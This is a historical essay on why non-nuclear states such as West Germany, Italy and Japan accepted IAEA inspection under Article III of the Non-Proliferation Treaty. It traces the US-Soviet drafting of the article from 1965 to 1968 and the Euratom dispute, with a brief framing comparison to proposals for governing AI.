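# Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: why non-nuclear states accepted inspection, and whether AI offers a comparable bargain

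## What were non-nuclear states asked to accept?

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. It gives up nuclear weapons and, under Article III, lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (the IAEA, or the Agency) inspect its civil nuclear industry. Nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these inspections.

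West Germany, Italy and Japan had growing civil nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons. Their governments objected to Article III at length but eventually accepted it. Their reasons for doing so are relevant again because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would offer states a similar trade: access to a powerful technology in return for inspection.

### How a civil programme can lead to a bomb

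Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent, so an enrichment plant raises the share. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium to the much higher concentrations suited to a weapon. Plutonium, another material for weapons, forms in the fuel of any ordinary uranium reactor. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

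A government can want either plant for legitimate commercial reasons, but even a fairly small one gives it the means to make weapon material, as Lahti (2009) notes in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Some governments sought that option on purpose, and others got it as a by-product of their power programmes. The amount of material needed for a bomb is small by industrial standards. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the Agency's current figures for the approximate amount at which a bomb cannot be ruled out: 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

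Safeguards, the treaty's word for the checks, are mostly bookkeeping, verified by visits. Each plant keeps records of its nuclear material, and the state sends reports to the inspectorate. Inspectors audit the records, then measure and sample the material to check that the records are accurate. Seals on stores and containers show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion, which is the removal of material from declared peaceful use to make explosives.

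In 1967 ten inspectors followed ten tons of spent fuel through a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York. Less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* by David Fischer, an official who had helped to negotiate the Agency's founding statute. That is a good result for a trial, but at a plant separating three tonnes of plutonium a year, a gap of 0.3 per cent would come to 9 kilograms, more than the Agency's threshold for a bomb.

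Some promises cannot be verified this way. George Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, recalls that he and the other negotiators thought it very hard to verify a promise not to give weapons away. If the treaty had existed before China's first test in 1964, an inspector would have struggled to establish that the Soviet Union had not passed China a design. Nuclear material in a declared plant is far easier to check, and the negotiators built Article III around it.

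### Inspection before the treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision. Under the Atoms for Peace programme that followed, the United States supplied many countries with research reactors and fuel. Each recipient promised to use them peacefully and to admit American inspectors. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed cooperation agreements with 42 countries, by Fischer's (2007) count, and all the agreements required safeguards.

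The early American agreements covered the reactor, its fuel and any material that came out of it, and in principle they let inspectors go anywhere at any time, as Ozga (2001) shows in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*. A buyer that breached an agreement only had to return the material. The United States did not export enrichment or reprocessing technology.

Then the suppliers began to compete. Britain sold power reactors to Italy and Japan without requiring safeguards on the natural uranium that fuelled them. The United States had at first refused to export uranium enriched above 20 per cent, but Britain had no such limit, and in 1958 American officials dropped theirs because they feared losing customers. The Soviet Union wrote no inspections into its agreements, but it did require its clients to return the spent fuel, which prevented them from keeping the plutonium. Lahti writes that an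 American refusal to supply could push a country to develop its own programme without outside control or to turn to another supplier, while generosity could spread the means of making bombs.

Eisenhower's speech also led to the IAEA, founded in 1957. The Agency then "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", Fischer writes. Its first case was a small Japanese research reactor, for which Canada had in effect donated the uranium. Both governments wanted the Agency to start inspecting. After several days of argument, the Agency's governing Board approved the arrangement in January 1959 by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. In 1961 the Agency adopted general rules that covered only smaller reactors. The Soviet Union sided with the opponents of safeguards until June 1963, when it reversed its position. After that, the Agency quickly extended the rules to reactors of any size, to reprocessing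 plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

The United States now decided to hand its inspections over to the Agency, and Britain did the same. Every American partner except Japan objected strenuously at first. Fischer explains that they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and didn't know whom the Agency might send, perhaps a citizen of a hostile state. They gave way because they still depended on American supplies. In mid-1964 the Agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors.

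The rules behind these numbers are known by their document number, INFCIRC/66, and are the best place to see what "safeguards" meant before the NPT. Under the 1968 text, *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)*, nuclear material came under inspection only if it was supplied through the Agency, a supplier and a buyer jointly asked the Agency to watch it, or a state volunteered it. Safeguards also covered plutonium produced from safeguarded fuel and material that passed through a safeguarded plant. But a state that mined its own uranium and used it in a reactor it had built itself had no obligations to the Agency under these rules. A factory could process both safeguarded and unsafeguarded uranium, and if the factory itself was not under safeguards, inspections there ended when the last of the safeguarded material left.

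The number of visits depended on the amount and kind of material, which the Agency expressed in "effective kilograms". Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to one per cent or more the formula is

$$\text{effective kilograms} = \text{weight in kilograms} \times (\text{enrichment})^2$$

so a tonne of uranium at 3 per cent comes to 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.9, and a tonne at 90 per cent comes to 810. For a reactor the Agency took the largest of three figures: the stock on site, the yearly throughput, and the plutonium or other fissionable material that the reactor could produce in a year. At one effective kilogram or less the Agency had no right to routine visits. The maximum then rose in steps to twelve visits a year, and above 60 effective kilograms inspectors had a right of access at all times.

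The Agency normally gave at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government had to approve each inspector in advance, could choose the route into the country, and could send its own officials to accompany the inspectors. Even on these terms, Fischer recalls, many governments were "taken aback, even shocked" at the idea of foreigners from an international body walking through their most advanced laboratories.

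Most of Western Europe stayed outside this system. In 1957 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which had its own inspectors. Fischer explains that they too designed their controls to satisfy a supplier, the United States, because they needed its fuel and technology. In 1958 the United States had to decide whether to accept Euratom's inspectors in place of the Agency's. Sterling Cole, the Agency's first director general, protested directly to Eisenhower. The American representative on the Board cabled that if Euratom got its way "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a united Western Europe, and they sided with Euratom. The Agency's inspectors remained shut out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

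Euratom's powers were in some respects stronger than the Agency's. Under the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the current text, inspectors have access at all times to all relevant places, data and people, and the European Commission can take material away from a company that breaks the rules. The system also covers civil material of any origin. But Euratom checks that material goes to the use its owner has declared, and material in military hands for defence purposes is exempt, so the system could coexist with a French weapons programme. Companies in West Germany and Italy already had inspectors looking at all their civil material. For them, the new element in Article III was inspectors from outside the Community.

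### The treaty's terms

In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states make the corresponding promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a non-nuclear-weapon state may not build nuclear charges even for digging canals or harbours, a use that some engineers took seriously in the 1960s.

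The first paragraph of Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards "on all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Source material is natural or depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The second paragraph bars every party from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making or processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved is under safeguards. The third requires inspections to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. The fourth obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, alone or together with other states. The practical limits on inspectors came later, in a 1971 model agreement,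 INFCIRC/153.

Article IV affirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the widest possible exchange of technology. Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and does not provide for inspections.

Article III greatly widened the duty to accept inspection. Under the older INFCIRC/66 rules, an inspector's right to enter a plant depended on where the plant or its fuel had come from, or on the owner's consent. Article III applies regardless of origin, so it covers even a reactor that a state built itself and fuels with uranium it mined. Specialists call this comprehensive safeguards. In one respect the treaty is looser than the INFCIRC/66 agreements, which forbade any military use of the items they covered. The NPT forbids only nuclear explosives,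 so a reactor for a submarine is not a breach.

Article III also changed how long safeguards lasted. Earlier safeguards on a delivery could lapse with the agreement that had created them, or end when the material went back to its supplier. The duty under Article III lasts as long as the state remains a party. A state may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The governments that signed in 1968 accepted an initial term of 25 years, which the parties extended indefinitely in 1995.

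Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was chairman of the Agency's Board when he wrote *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, counted the inspection clause among the hardest for the non-nuclear states to accept. He observed that under Atoms for Peace they had been used to accepting limits only in return for assistance. Under the treaty, they had to accept total and permanent limits without getting any particular reactor or shipment of fuel in return. They had already given up the bomb, and in practice peaceful explosions too, in exchange for what he called "pious assurances" about disarmament.

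The treaty's text supports him, and the second paragraph of Article III makes the position look even odder. Members could go on selling reactors and fuel to a country outside the NPT, with safeguards required only on the nuclear material involved in the sale, while a non-nuclear country that joined had to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. At the end of 1995, India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba were still under the old item-by-item rules.

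Goldschmidt's contrast needs qualifying, because the older deals were not free exchanges between equals either. Washington sent the Agency's inspectors to its partners against their wishes. Supply also still mattered after 1968. US fuel sold to Belgium, Italy and West Germany was under Euratom's safeguards, not the Agency's. Fischer concludes that Article III would in practice have made those sales unlawful until the buyers ratified the treaty and accepted the Agency's safeguards. These countries' incentive was to keep the deliveries they already had.

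### The Geneva committee

The states with the most to open up had little part in the formal drafting. That took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairmen. Seventeen states took part:

- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Italy
- the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania
- Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden

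The eighteenth seat belonged to France, but President de Gaulle's government refused to fill it. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had no seat, so Italy was the only Euratom member taking part, and Bunn adds that it had not been very active in Euratom. Japan had no seat either. According to the committee's own report, issued under its new name, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1969), Japan joined on 3 July 1969 and the Netherlands on 7 August, more than a year after the treaty opened for signature.

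So the West German government had to press its case through allies, above all the United States. American diplomats took drafts to the Euratom capitals and brought back objections, while also negotiating in Geneva with a Soviet delegation that wanted the Agency's inspectors inside West Germany.

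## How did the text of Article III reach its final form?

American officials wanted IAEA inspectors in the treaty from an early stage. In May 1964 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), put two treaty designs to his colleagues in Washington. Under both, non-nuclear states would accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful activities, according to the U.S. State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a once-secret internal history by Robert Lambert. The draft that the Americans brought to Geneva in August 1965 was much weaker. Its Article III covered every party, with or without nuclear weapons, but required them only to "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards. These could be the IAEA's "or equivalent", which left room for Euratom. The head of the American delegation told the committee that the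 article stated a line of policy, not precise obligations. Bunn attributes the vagueness to Washington's failure to get its European allies to agree on anything firmer.

Roland Timerbaev points out in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Soviet draft of September 1965 had no inspection clause. Timerbaev belonged to the Soviet delegation in Geneva and later represented Moscow at the IAEA. He recalls that the sharpest critics of the American text were in the United States, where the Atomic Energy Commission wanted compulsory safeguards and had support in Congress.

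Over the next year both governments changed their positions. In March 1966 the Soviet delegate said that his government would consider IAEA safeguards once the main articles were ready. In July Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, told the committee that non-nuclear states should be obliged to accept inspection. On 17 November, at talks in New York, the two sides exchanged one-sentence drafts. Both made safeguards compulsory for non-nuclear states only. The Soviet draft named the IAEA as the inspector, while the American one specified only international safeguards.

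Settling that difference took another fourteen months. Foster privately leaned toward the Soviet side. He told President Johnson in December 1966 that Moscow would not accept Euratom's controls, because they amounted to America's allies inspecting each other, and that Washington should persuade the allies to accept the Agency's controls instead. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said in a television interview that he had no problem with Euratom's inspectors himself, but that other regions might want to form inspection "families" of their own and he didn't know how to convince 120 other countries.

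Fisher suggested a solution in which Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books from time to time. On 24 March 1967 Foster gave Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman, a draft along these lines. The IAEA would verify that Euratom's system was effective. If the two organisations could not agree within three years on how to do this, the IAEA's own safeguards would apply. Diplomats called this kind of automatic switch a "guillotine". The West German government rejected the draft, although Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, thought it acceptable.

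By this time the superpowers had settled much of the rest of the treaty. Rusk recommended presenting it without the inspection article, and Johnson suggested this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when they met in June. On 24 August 1967 the two delegations submitted separate but identical drafts in which Article III was blank. Timerbaev explains that the drafts were separate because Moscow was not politically ready to submit an incomplete text jointly. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that the article was left blank in August 1967, not in 1966 as Bunn's account has it.

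These were the main versions:

| Date | Proposed by | What states would accept | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1965 | United States | To "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards of the IAEA "or equivalent" | Covers all parties, with almost no binding duty |
| 17 November 1966 | Each side separately | IAEA control (Soviet) or international safeguards (American) | Binding, and only on non-nuclear states |
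| 24 March 1967 | United States | IAEA checks on the existing system, or full IAEA safeguards after three years | Gives Euratom a role, with a deadline |
| 24 August 1967 | Both, in identical texts | Nothing yet: Article III blank | Lets the rest of the treaty go forward |
| 1 September 1967 | Soviet co-chairman | "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards" | Allows agreements "together with other States" |
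| 2 November 1967 | United States | "Safeguards, as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA | Drops the label "IAEA safeguards" |
| 9 November 1967 | Soviet co-chairman | Safeguards "in accordance with" the IAEA's Statute and system | Ties the safeguards themselves to the Agency's rules |
| 18 January 1968 | Both, in identical texts | The wording of 2 November | Adds an American interpretation outside the text |

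### A draft that each side credited to the other

The text of 1 September came out of informal talks below the level of ambassador. In May and June 1967 Bunn and his colleague Culver Gleysteen met Timerbaev and another Soviet delegate, V. V. Shustov, many times. On a trip up the mountain above Montreux, Timerbaev made the suggestion that later broke the deadlock. The IAEA's Statute allows it to apply safeguards to an arrangement between several states if they ask for it. So the treaty could require non-nuclear states to make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group, although the treaty would not name Euratom. They could settle in that negotiation how much the IAEA's inspectors would do in their countries. The Soviet delegation could also cite a neutral precedent, because the Latin American states had used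 a similar formula in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made their region a nuclear-free zone.

Bunn then wrote a draft, taking wording from the Tlatelolco treaty, the Agency's own documents and earlier American texts, and adding the accountant idea and Timerbaev's formula. The two Soviet delegates assigned to work with him made changes. Neither side had the authority to do this, because both were still under the instructions that had produced the deadlock. So they agreed that the Americans would report the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets would report it to Moscow as an American one. Such American cables went to many officials, some of them opposed to any concession. Foster told Rusk directly what had happened.

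Timerbaev confirms the arrangement and adds that it nearly failed. When the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, discussed the text with Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, Thompson called it the Roshchin plan and Gromyko called it the Foster plan. Thompson's report of the conversation caused much confusion in the State Department.

The later pages of Lambert's history, which the U.S. State Department (2018) also released, do not mention this. They describe the text only as a Soviet offer, which Roshchin presents to Foster on 1 September. Roshchin says that he will recommend it to Moscow but cannot promise approval, and Foster replies that he is not sure Washington or the allies will like it either.

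Lambert's footnotes for the episode cite the delegation's cables, which Bunn says disguised the draft's origin. Lambert's silence about Bunn's story is therefore weak evidence against it, and some of what he records supports it. On 26 August Foster asked the Soviets whether they would accept the phrase "all source or special fissionable materials in all peaceful nuclear activities". Shortly after that meeting, Bunn and Gleysteen listed six things missing from the previous Soviet draft. The "Soviet" text that appeared six days after the meeting contained Foster's phrase, with one letter changed. It also supplied four of the six missing items and partly supplied the other two.

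The two memoirs are not fully independent, since Timerbaev quotes an earlier book by Bunn when describing the mountain scene. They also compress the timetable. Timerbaev had returned to Moscow before the text was finished, and in late August the Soviet partners were Shustov and M. V. Antyasov. Even so, joint authorship is by far the best explanation of how so much American language got into a Soviet offer.

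### What the September text settled

Most of the final article was already in this draft. Non-nuclear states would accept safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of their promises under the treaty. The phrase limits the inspectors' task to finding out whether a state is diverting material to nuclear explosives. State Department officials listed it first among the Soviet concessions. The phrase also bears on the treaty's submarine exception. The American delegation told the Soviets in writing that a nuclear-powered submarine was not a "weapon" and that Article III provided no inspection of its fuel. Timerbaev writes that the Soviets agreed.

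Timerbaev's formula about acting "together with other States" went into the fourth paragraph. Roshchin warned in September that any attempt to name Euratom would endanger the whole project. The West Germans objected on legal grounds that the formula might not cover Euratom, because it was a supranational organisation and not just several states acting together. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the Americans that Euratom could not act without France, which did not intend to sign. Foster's delegation was alarmed and saw little point in fighting for clearer wording if Euratom could not use it.

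On 25 September Gromyko gave Rusk a revised version of this paragraph. It changed "may conclude" to "shall conclude" in the provision on non-nuclear states' agreements with the IAEA, which made the agreement itself an obligation. The word "shall" stayed in the treaty. Gromyko also wanted the paragraph to mention the Agency's safeguards system. Foster objected that this made Euratom's right to negotiate less clear, and the Soviets did not insist.

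The same paragraph set a timetable. A state had to open negotiations with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the day it ratified if that came later. The agreement had to take effect within 18 months after talks began. The Americans had wanted three years in all and Italy five, while the Soviet delegation's guidelines had allowed only one and a half. Roshchin defended the two-year total on the grounds that the Tlatelolco treaty used the same period.

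Washington told the allies that in practice they would have more than three years, because the treaty would take about 18 months to enter into force and exploratory talks could start at once. Foster also told Rusk that a Euratom government could withhold ratification if the talks went badly. The Italians still thought the text contained a guillotine, but British officials who analysed it did not. The article does not specify what happens if the 18 months allowed for negotiations run out without an agreement.

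The Americans and Soviets also disagreed about plants abroad. The September text extended safeguards to peaceful activities "carried out by" a non-nuclear state "anywhere". The Soviets did not mean this to cover activities inside nuclear-weapon states, and told the Americans that a joint Franco-German facility at Grenoble would be exempt. The Americans thought safeguards should apply wherever a non-nuclear state had effective control. Albert Willot, a Belgian expert, preferred the Soviet reading. France would not admit treaty inspectors, so under the American reading Euratom officials could argue that Euratom's other members were no longer free to build and control plants in France.

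The American delegation could have asked for an explicit exception for nuclear-weapon states, but it feared this would raise awkward questions about the uninspected plants in those states. In November the phrase became "carried out under its control anywhere". Fisher explained to Roshchin that if a state did not control a plant, no treaty language could make it apply safeguards there.

The United States took two months to get its allies' permission to answer the September text. West Germany and Italy considered that text worse than the American draft, which had at least provided for verification of Euratom's own system. Fisher told Rusk and Johnson that the question was whether the United States would insist on spelling out a special arrangement for Euratom, even at the risk of losing the treaty. He reported that the Soviets would let the Americans state publicly that an agreement between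 the IAEA and Euratom was possible, but would not write the verification of Euratom into the article.

On 5 October Washington told the NATO governments that it could accept the Soviet text as it stood but would try to improve it. After Euratom's non-nuclear members agreed on five principles of their own, the NATO council took note on 31 October that the Americans would go ahead, without committing the allies to the result.

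### "IAEA safeguards" or "safeguards, as set forth in an agreement"

Fisher gave Roshchin the American reply on 2 November. It left out a Soviet sentence on inspecting facilities as well as materials, but its most important change was to the opening words. Instead of accepting "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", as in the September text, a state would accept "safeguards, as set forth in an agreement". That agreement was "to be negotiated and concluded" with the Agency, following its Statute and safeguards system.

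Under the September wording, a state accepted the Agency's safeguards themselves, and its agreement would presumably fill in the details. Under the new wording the agreement came first, so Euratom could hope to negotiate one in which its own inspectors did most of the inspecting. Fisher denied that this was a loophole. He told Roshchin that the IAEA always signed an agreement before it inspected anything, and that the result could not "conceivably be anything other than IAEA safeguards". Roshchin called the proposal evasive because nobody could tell what kind of safeguards the later negotiations would produce. Moscow had also persuaded its own allies to accept inspection on the understanding that there would be a single system.

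A week later, on 9 November, Roshchin suggested a variant in which states would accept "safeguards, in accordance with the Statute of the IAEA" and its safeguards system, "as set forth in an agreement to be concluded" with the Agency. He kept nearly all the American wording, but deleted "negotiated and" and moved the reference to the Agency's rules so that it described the safeguards instead of the agreement.

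John Leddy, the assistant secretary of state for Europe, had already objected to a similar change of order. He thought it would force Euratom to accept the Agency's system itself and rule out an arrangement in which the IAEA only verified Euratom's work. Foster disagreed and urged Rusk to accept the Soviet variant. He reminded Rusk that the 2 November sentence had been a negotiating move, and that the delegation had expected to fall back on a version with "IAEA safeguards" in it. The British thought the difference was mainly one of presentation, and would be smaller still if the Americans put a comma after "IAEA" in their own sentence. ACDA officials later worried about what would happen if it became known that the two sides had been "within a comma of agreement".

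Rusk followed Leddy and wrote to Gromyko that the 2 November text was the most he could reasonably hope to get the essential non-nuclear states to sign. Thompson delivered the message on 13 November, and Gromyko refused. He said the Euratom countries were trying to escape "honest" verification and to blackmail the Soviet Union. He also said the Agency would merely be checking papers, a method the United States itself had rejected when Moscow proposed cuts in military budgets. He did not mention Roshchin's variant, but Roshchin soon told a British colleague that Moscow had turned that down too.

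The official Soviet reply of 18 November was milder. Moscow insisted on a single system of control by the IAEA but would accept everything else in the American text, so from then on the superpowers disagreed about only one sentence of it.

Consulting the allies did not settle the wording. Rusk asked the NATO governments and Japan to respond to three alternatives: the American text, Roshchin's variant, and a British version that kept the words "IAEA safeguards". Japan and the NATO members outside Euratom could accept any of them. Among the Euratom states, West Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg would accept only the American text. The Netherlands preferred the British version but would accept the American one, and Italy had reservations about all three.

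In December some senior State Department officials began to consider dropping the article. Philip Farley, a deputy assistant secretary, proposed replacing it with a general appeal for safeguards. He argued that inspectors would see only declared plants and that a government that wanted a bomb could always withdraw from the treaty. Henry Owen, who ran the department's policy planning, wanted to press for the 2 November text until 15 January and then settle for an appeal.

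ACDA fought this proposal. Its officials wrote that Egypt would go on suspecting Israel unless somebody inspected Israeli plants, and that suspicion between rivals was one of the main pressures on states to acquire nuclear weapons. They also argued that the article would bring inspectors into Eastern Europe. They doubted that dropping it would satisfy the unhappy allies, who objected more to giving up nuclear weapons indefinitely under Articles I and II.

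### The package of January 1968

The Soviet side moved first, on 15 January, the day Owen had proposed as a deadline. Roshchin established that the Americans had nothing better to offer than their 2 November text. He then told Fisher that Moscow would accept it on the one condition that Fisher repeat, as a formal statement, his remark that the result could only be IAEA safeguards.

The American delegation was willing to go some way and drafted a sentence about a "universal system". Washington preferred a weaker statement and authorized Fisher to say that any safeguards agreement had to let the Agency give an assurance that nobody was diverting material. Roshchin noticed the difference. He also asked Fisher to comment on a statement that the Agency's control would apply in the Euratom countries after two years, which would have restored the "guillotine" deadline. Fisher replied that Euratom's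 system would continue to exist. Roshchin answered that Moscow had always wanted a single system but would not object if independent ones continued.

On 17 January Fisher proposed a package in which the Soviets would accept the American safeguards article with the explanation attached. In return, the Americans would submit the Soviet clause on the treaty's duration, under which a conference after 25 years would decide on an extension. Moscow would also release agreed texts on peaceful uses and disarmament, which it had been holding back until Article III was ready. Roshchin had his government's consent on the morning of 18 January, and that afternoon both delegations submitted complete and identical drafts. Other articles changed before the treaty opened for signature in July, but the wording of Article III did not, and it included a sentence that the Americans had written expecting to abandon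 it.

Each co-chairman then explained the article in his own way. Roshchin told the committee that it established international control by the IAEA over all nuclear material in the peaceful activities of non-nuclear states. Fisher gave three principles, which the Americans had already outlined to the Soviets the previous summer:

1. All parties must be able to have confidence in the safeguards. Agreements must therefore allow the IAEA to provide assurance that nobody is diverting material. (The second sentence was the addition made for Moscow.)
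2. Non-nuclear states may negotiate with the IAEA one by one or together, and the IAEA may make an agreement with another international organisation to which they belong.
3. To avoid needless duplication, the IAEA should make use of existing records and safeguards, as long as it can satisfy itself that no material is going to nuclear explosives.

The second principle describes Euratom without naming it. The third protects a role for Euratom's inspectors but leaves the final judgement with the IAEA. Neither the article nor the principles specify how many visits the Agency would need before it was satisfied. In October Washington had told its allies only that the arrangement would fall between duplicating Euratom's work and a "paper inspection" of its records. A British diplomat had predicted in September that Moscow might tolerate interpretations it could not accept as treaty language, which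 is roughly what happened.

### Why Moscow settled

The Soviet Union made most of the concession in January. Timerbaev suggests otherwise, writing that Johnson called in the "heavy artillery" in December by sending the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a confidential message urging him to accept the article. The letter in the U.S. State Department history is much gentler. In it, Johnson answers a friendly message from Kiesinger and reassures him that the American delegation has orders to stick to the 2 November text, the version Bonn preferred.

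The superpowers were running out of time to agree on the treaty. In December the UN General Assembly had asked for a full report by 15 March 1968. The non-nuclear states had also secured their own conference, which the superpowers managed to postpone only from March to August. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, told an ACDA official in mid-December that the non-nuclear powers were ganging up on both governments and that only a month or two remained to reach agreement.

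The American embassy in Moscow later offered a similar explanation, that the Soviets had probably concluded they could resist objections more easily once a full text had been presented. The embassy blamed the earlier delay on slow decision-making, which fits Vorontsov's complaint that the Politburo, a political body, had to rule on an essentially technical question. West German officials suspected a connection with the Vietnam War, but the embassy thought the war would make Moscow less willing to compromise.

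Officials in Washington agreed with the embassy and added a longer-term reason. They inferred that Moscow had at first seen the treaty mainly as an extra layer of control over West Germany, but that China's nuclear tests and the Middle East war of June 1967 had since given it a wider interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. These officials were also trying to reassure Bonn at the time. A paper on Soviet foreign policy that the Politburo approved in January 1967, which Timerbaev quotes, still singled out West Germany by name among the states to be kept from nuclear weapons.

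According to Timerbaev, the Soviet Union had not given up much. Soviet officials judged that the 2 November wording, though less explicit, would still bring IAEA control into the Euratom countries through inspections and checks on Euratom's reports. They also expected France, Belgium and the Netherlands to favour strict control, because none of them wanted West Germany to have nuclear weapons. He says the Soviets kept insisting on the earlier version partly to make the United States hurry its talks with West Germany.

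If this is right, Gromyko's anger in November was largely a bargaining tactic. But Vorontsov reported that top officials in Moscow regarded the American position as an ultimatum, and American diplomats found in December that the Soviet government seemed to really believe the IAEA would only check papers. The specialists may have been satisfied well before their superiors, which would explain why Roshchin's one condition in January was a public assurance that the Agency's safeguards in the Euratom countries would be real.

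## Why did Euratom's members object to the Agency's inspectors?

Euratom's members objected to a second set of inspectors, from an organisation to which the Soviet Union belonged, who would enter plants in West Germany and Italy but not in France. They did not object to inspection itself, since they already had Euratom's inspectors. The Department of Safeguards' *Study on the Comparison between IAEA and Euratom Safeguards* (1967), a French-language paper in the European Union's archives, found that Euratom's control of nuclear material was tighter and more complex than the IAEA's, but that the two systems' methods were comparable and compatible.

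Euratom's members objected partly because of who the inspectors might be. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a note for French embassies, records that the West Germans and Italians, followed by the Dutch and Belgians, valued Euratom's system because it kept the Eastern bloc out. British diplomats heard similar fears in all six capitals, including that the IAEA might absorb Euratom's powers and that inspectors from the nuclear-weapon states might take commercial secrets, according to the archive's introduction to Thomson (1966), *German Views on Non-Proliferation*, a memorandum by a Foreign Office planner.

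The Agency's existing rules partly addressed the fear of Soviet inspectors, since a host government had to approve each inspector in advance. A government could not remove the Soviet Union from the Agency's Board, but the British ambassador to NATO pointed out in September 1967 that Euratom's potential friends had a majority on it.

Some officials feared for the survival of the European Community. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, told Leddy that the Soviets wanted to destroy it. Leddy found this hard to believe, because most people saw the latest Soviet draft as an attempt to accommodate Euratom. But Gaja's suspicion had some basis, since Hughes (1967), in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, had reported to the acting secretary of state that Moscow objected to an American reading of the treaty that would let a united Western Europe have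 nuclear weapons.

### Who owned the material

The legal argument was based on ownership. According to the U.S. State Department history, Euratom owned all the fissionable material in peaceful use in the six countries. It also had four facilities that even the host country's officials could not inspect without its consent. If the West German government promised the IAEA access, it would therefore be promising access to material it did not own and, in some places, had no right to inspect on its own. Foster made this argument to the Soviets in August 1967, telling them that if they wanted safeguards on this material, the IAEA would need an agreement with Euratom. Fisher said later that the Soviets had understood the point and never disputed it.

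Ownership explained why Euratom had to take part in the negotiations, but it did not justify keeping the Agency's inspectors out. Opponents needed a stricter reading of the Euratom treaty to do that, and the European Commission, which had taken over Euratom's safeguards in 1967, provided one. In September the Commission advised that the Community could negotiate with the Agency but could not accept more checking than the United States carried out on the fuel it supplied to Euratom. ACDA saw "virtually no chance" of an agreement on those terms.

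In October the Commission also criticised a Dutch amendment that accepted IAEA safeguards by name. It thought the wording might simply add the Agency's controls to Euratom's. It wanted the IAEA instead to verify, using scientific methods both organisations had approved, that Euratom's control was effective and equivalent to the IAEA's. At the end of the month Brandt wrote to Rusk that the Commission had gone further and ruled that none of the American or Soviet drafts was compatible with the Euratom treaty, and that no article prescribing IAEA safeguards could be.

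The Commission's president, Jean Rey, was more accommodating when he visited Washington in February 1968. He thought the Community could accept the January text if all parties interpreted it the same way, but the Commission would not give a final verdict until it had seen the agreement with the IAEA. So the legal conflict was negotiable, and much of it depended on how much inspection that agreement would allow.

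### The problem of France

Euratom's inspectors had so far applied the same controls to civil material in all six countries. If the five non-nuclear members also accepted IAEA inspectors, they would face two sets of inspectors while France faced only one. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, France's partners argued that this unequal treatment would lead to Euratom's "withering away".

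West German officials reasoned that if Euratom broke up, the IAEA would still inspect West Germany, but nobody would inspect France. Gaja added that France could then gain a commercial advantage by attracting nuclear investment, but Leddy doubted this.

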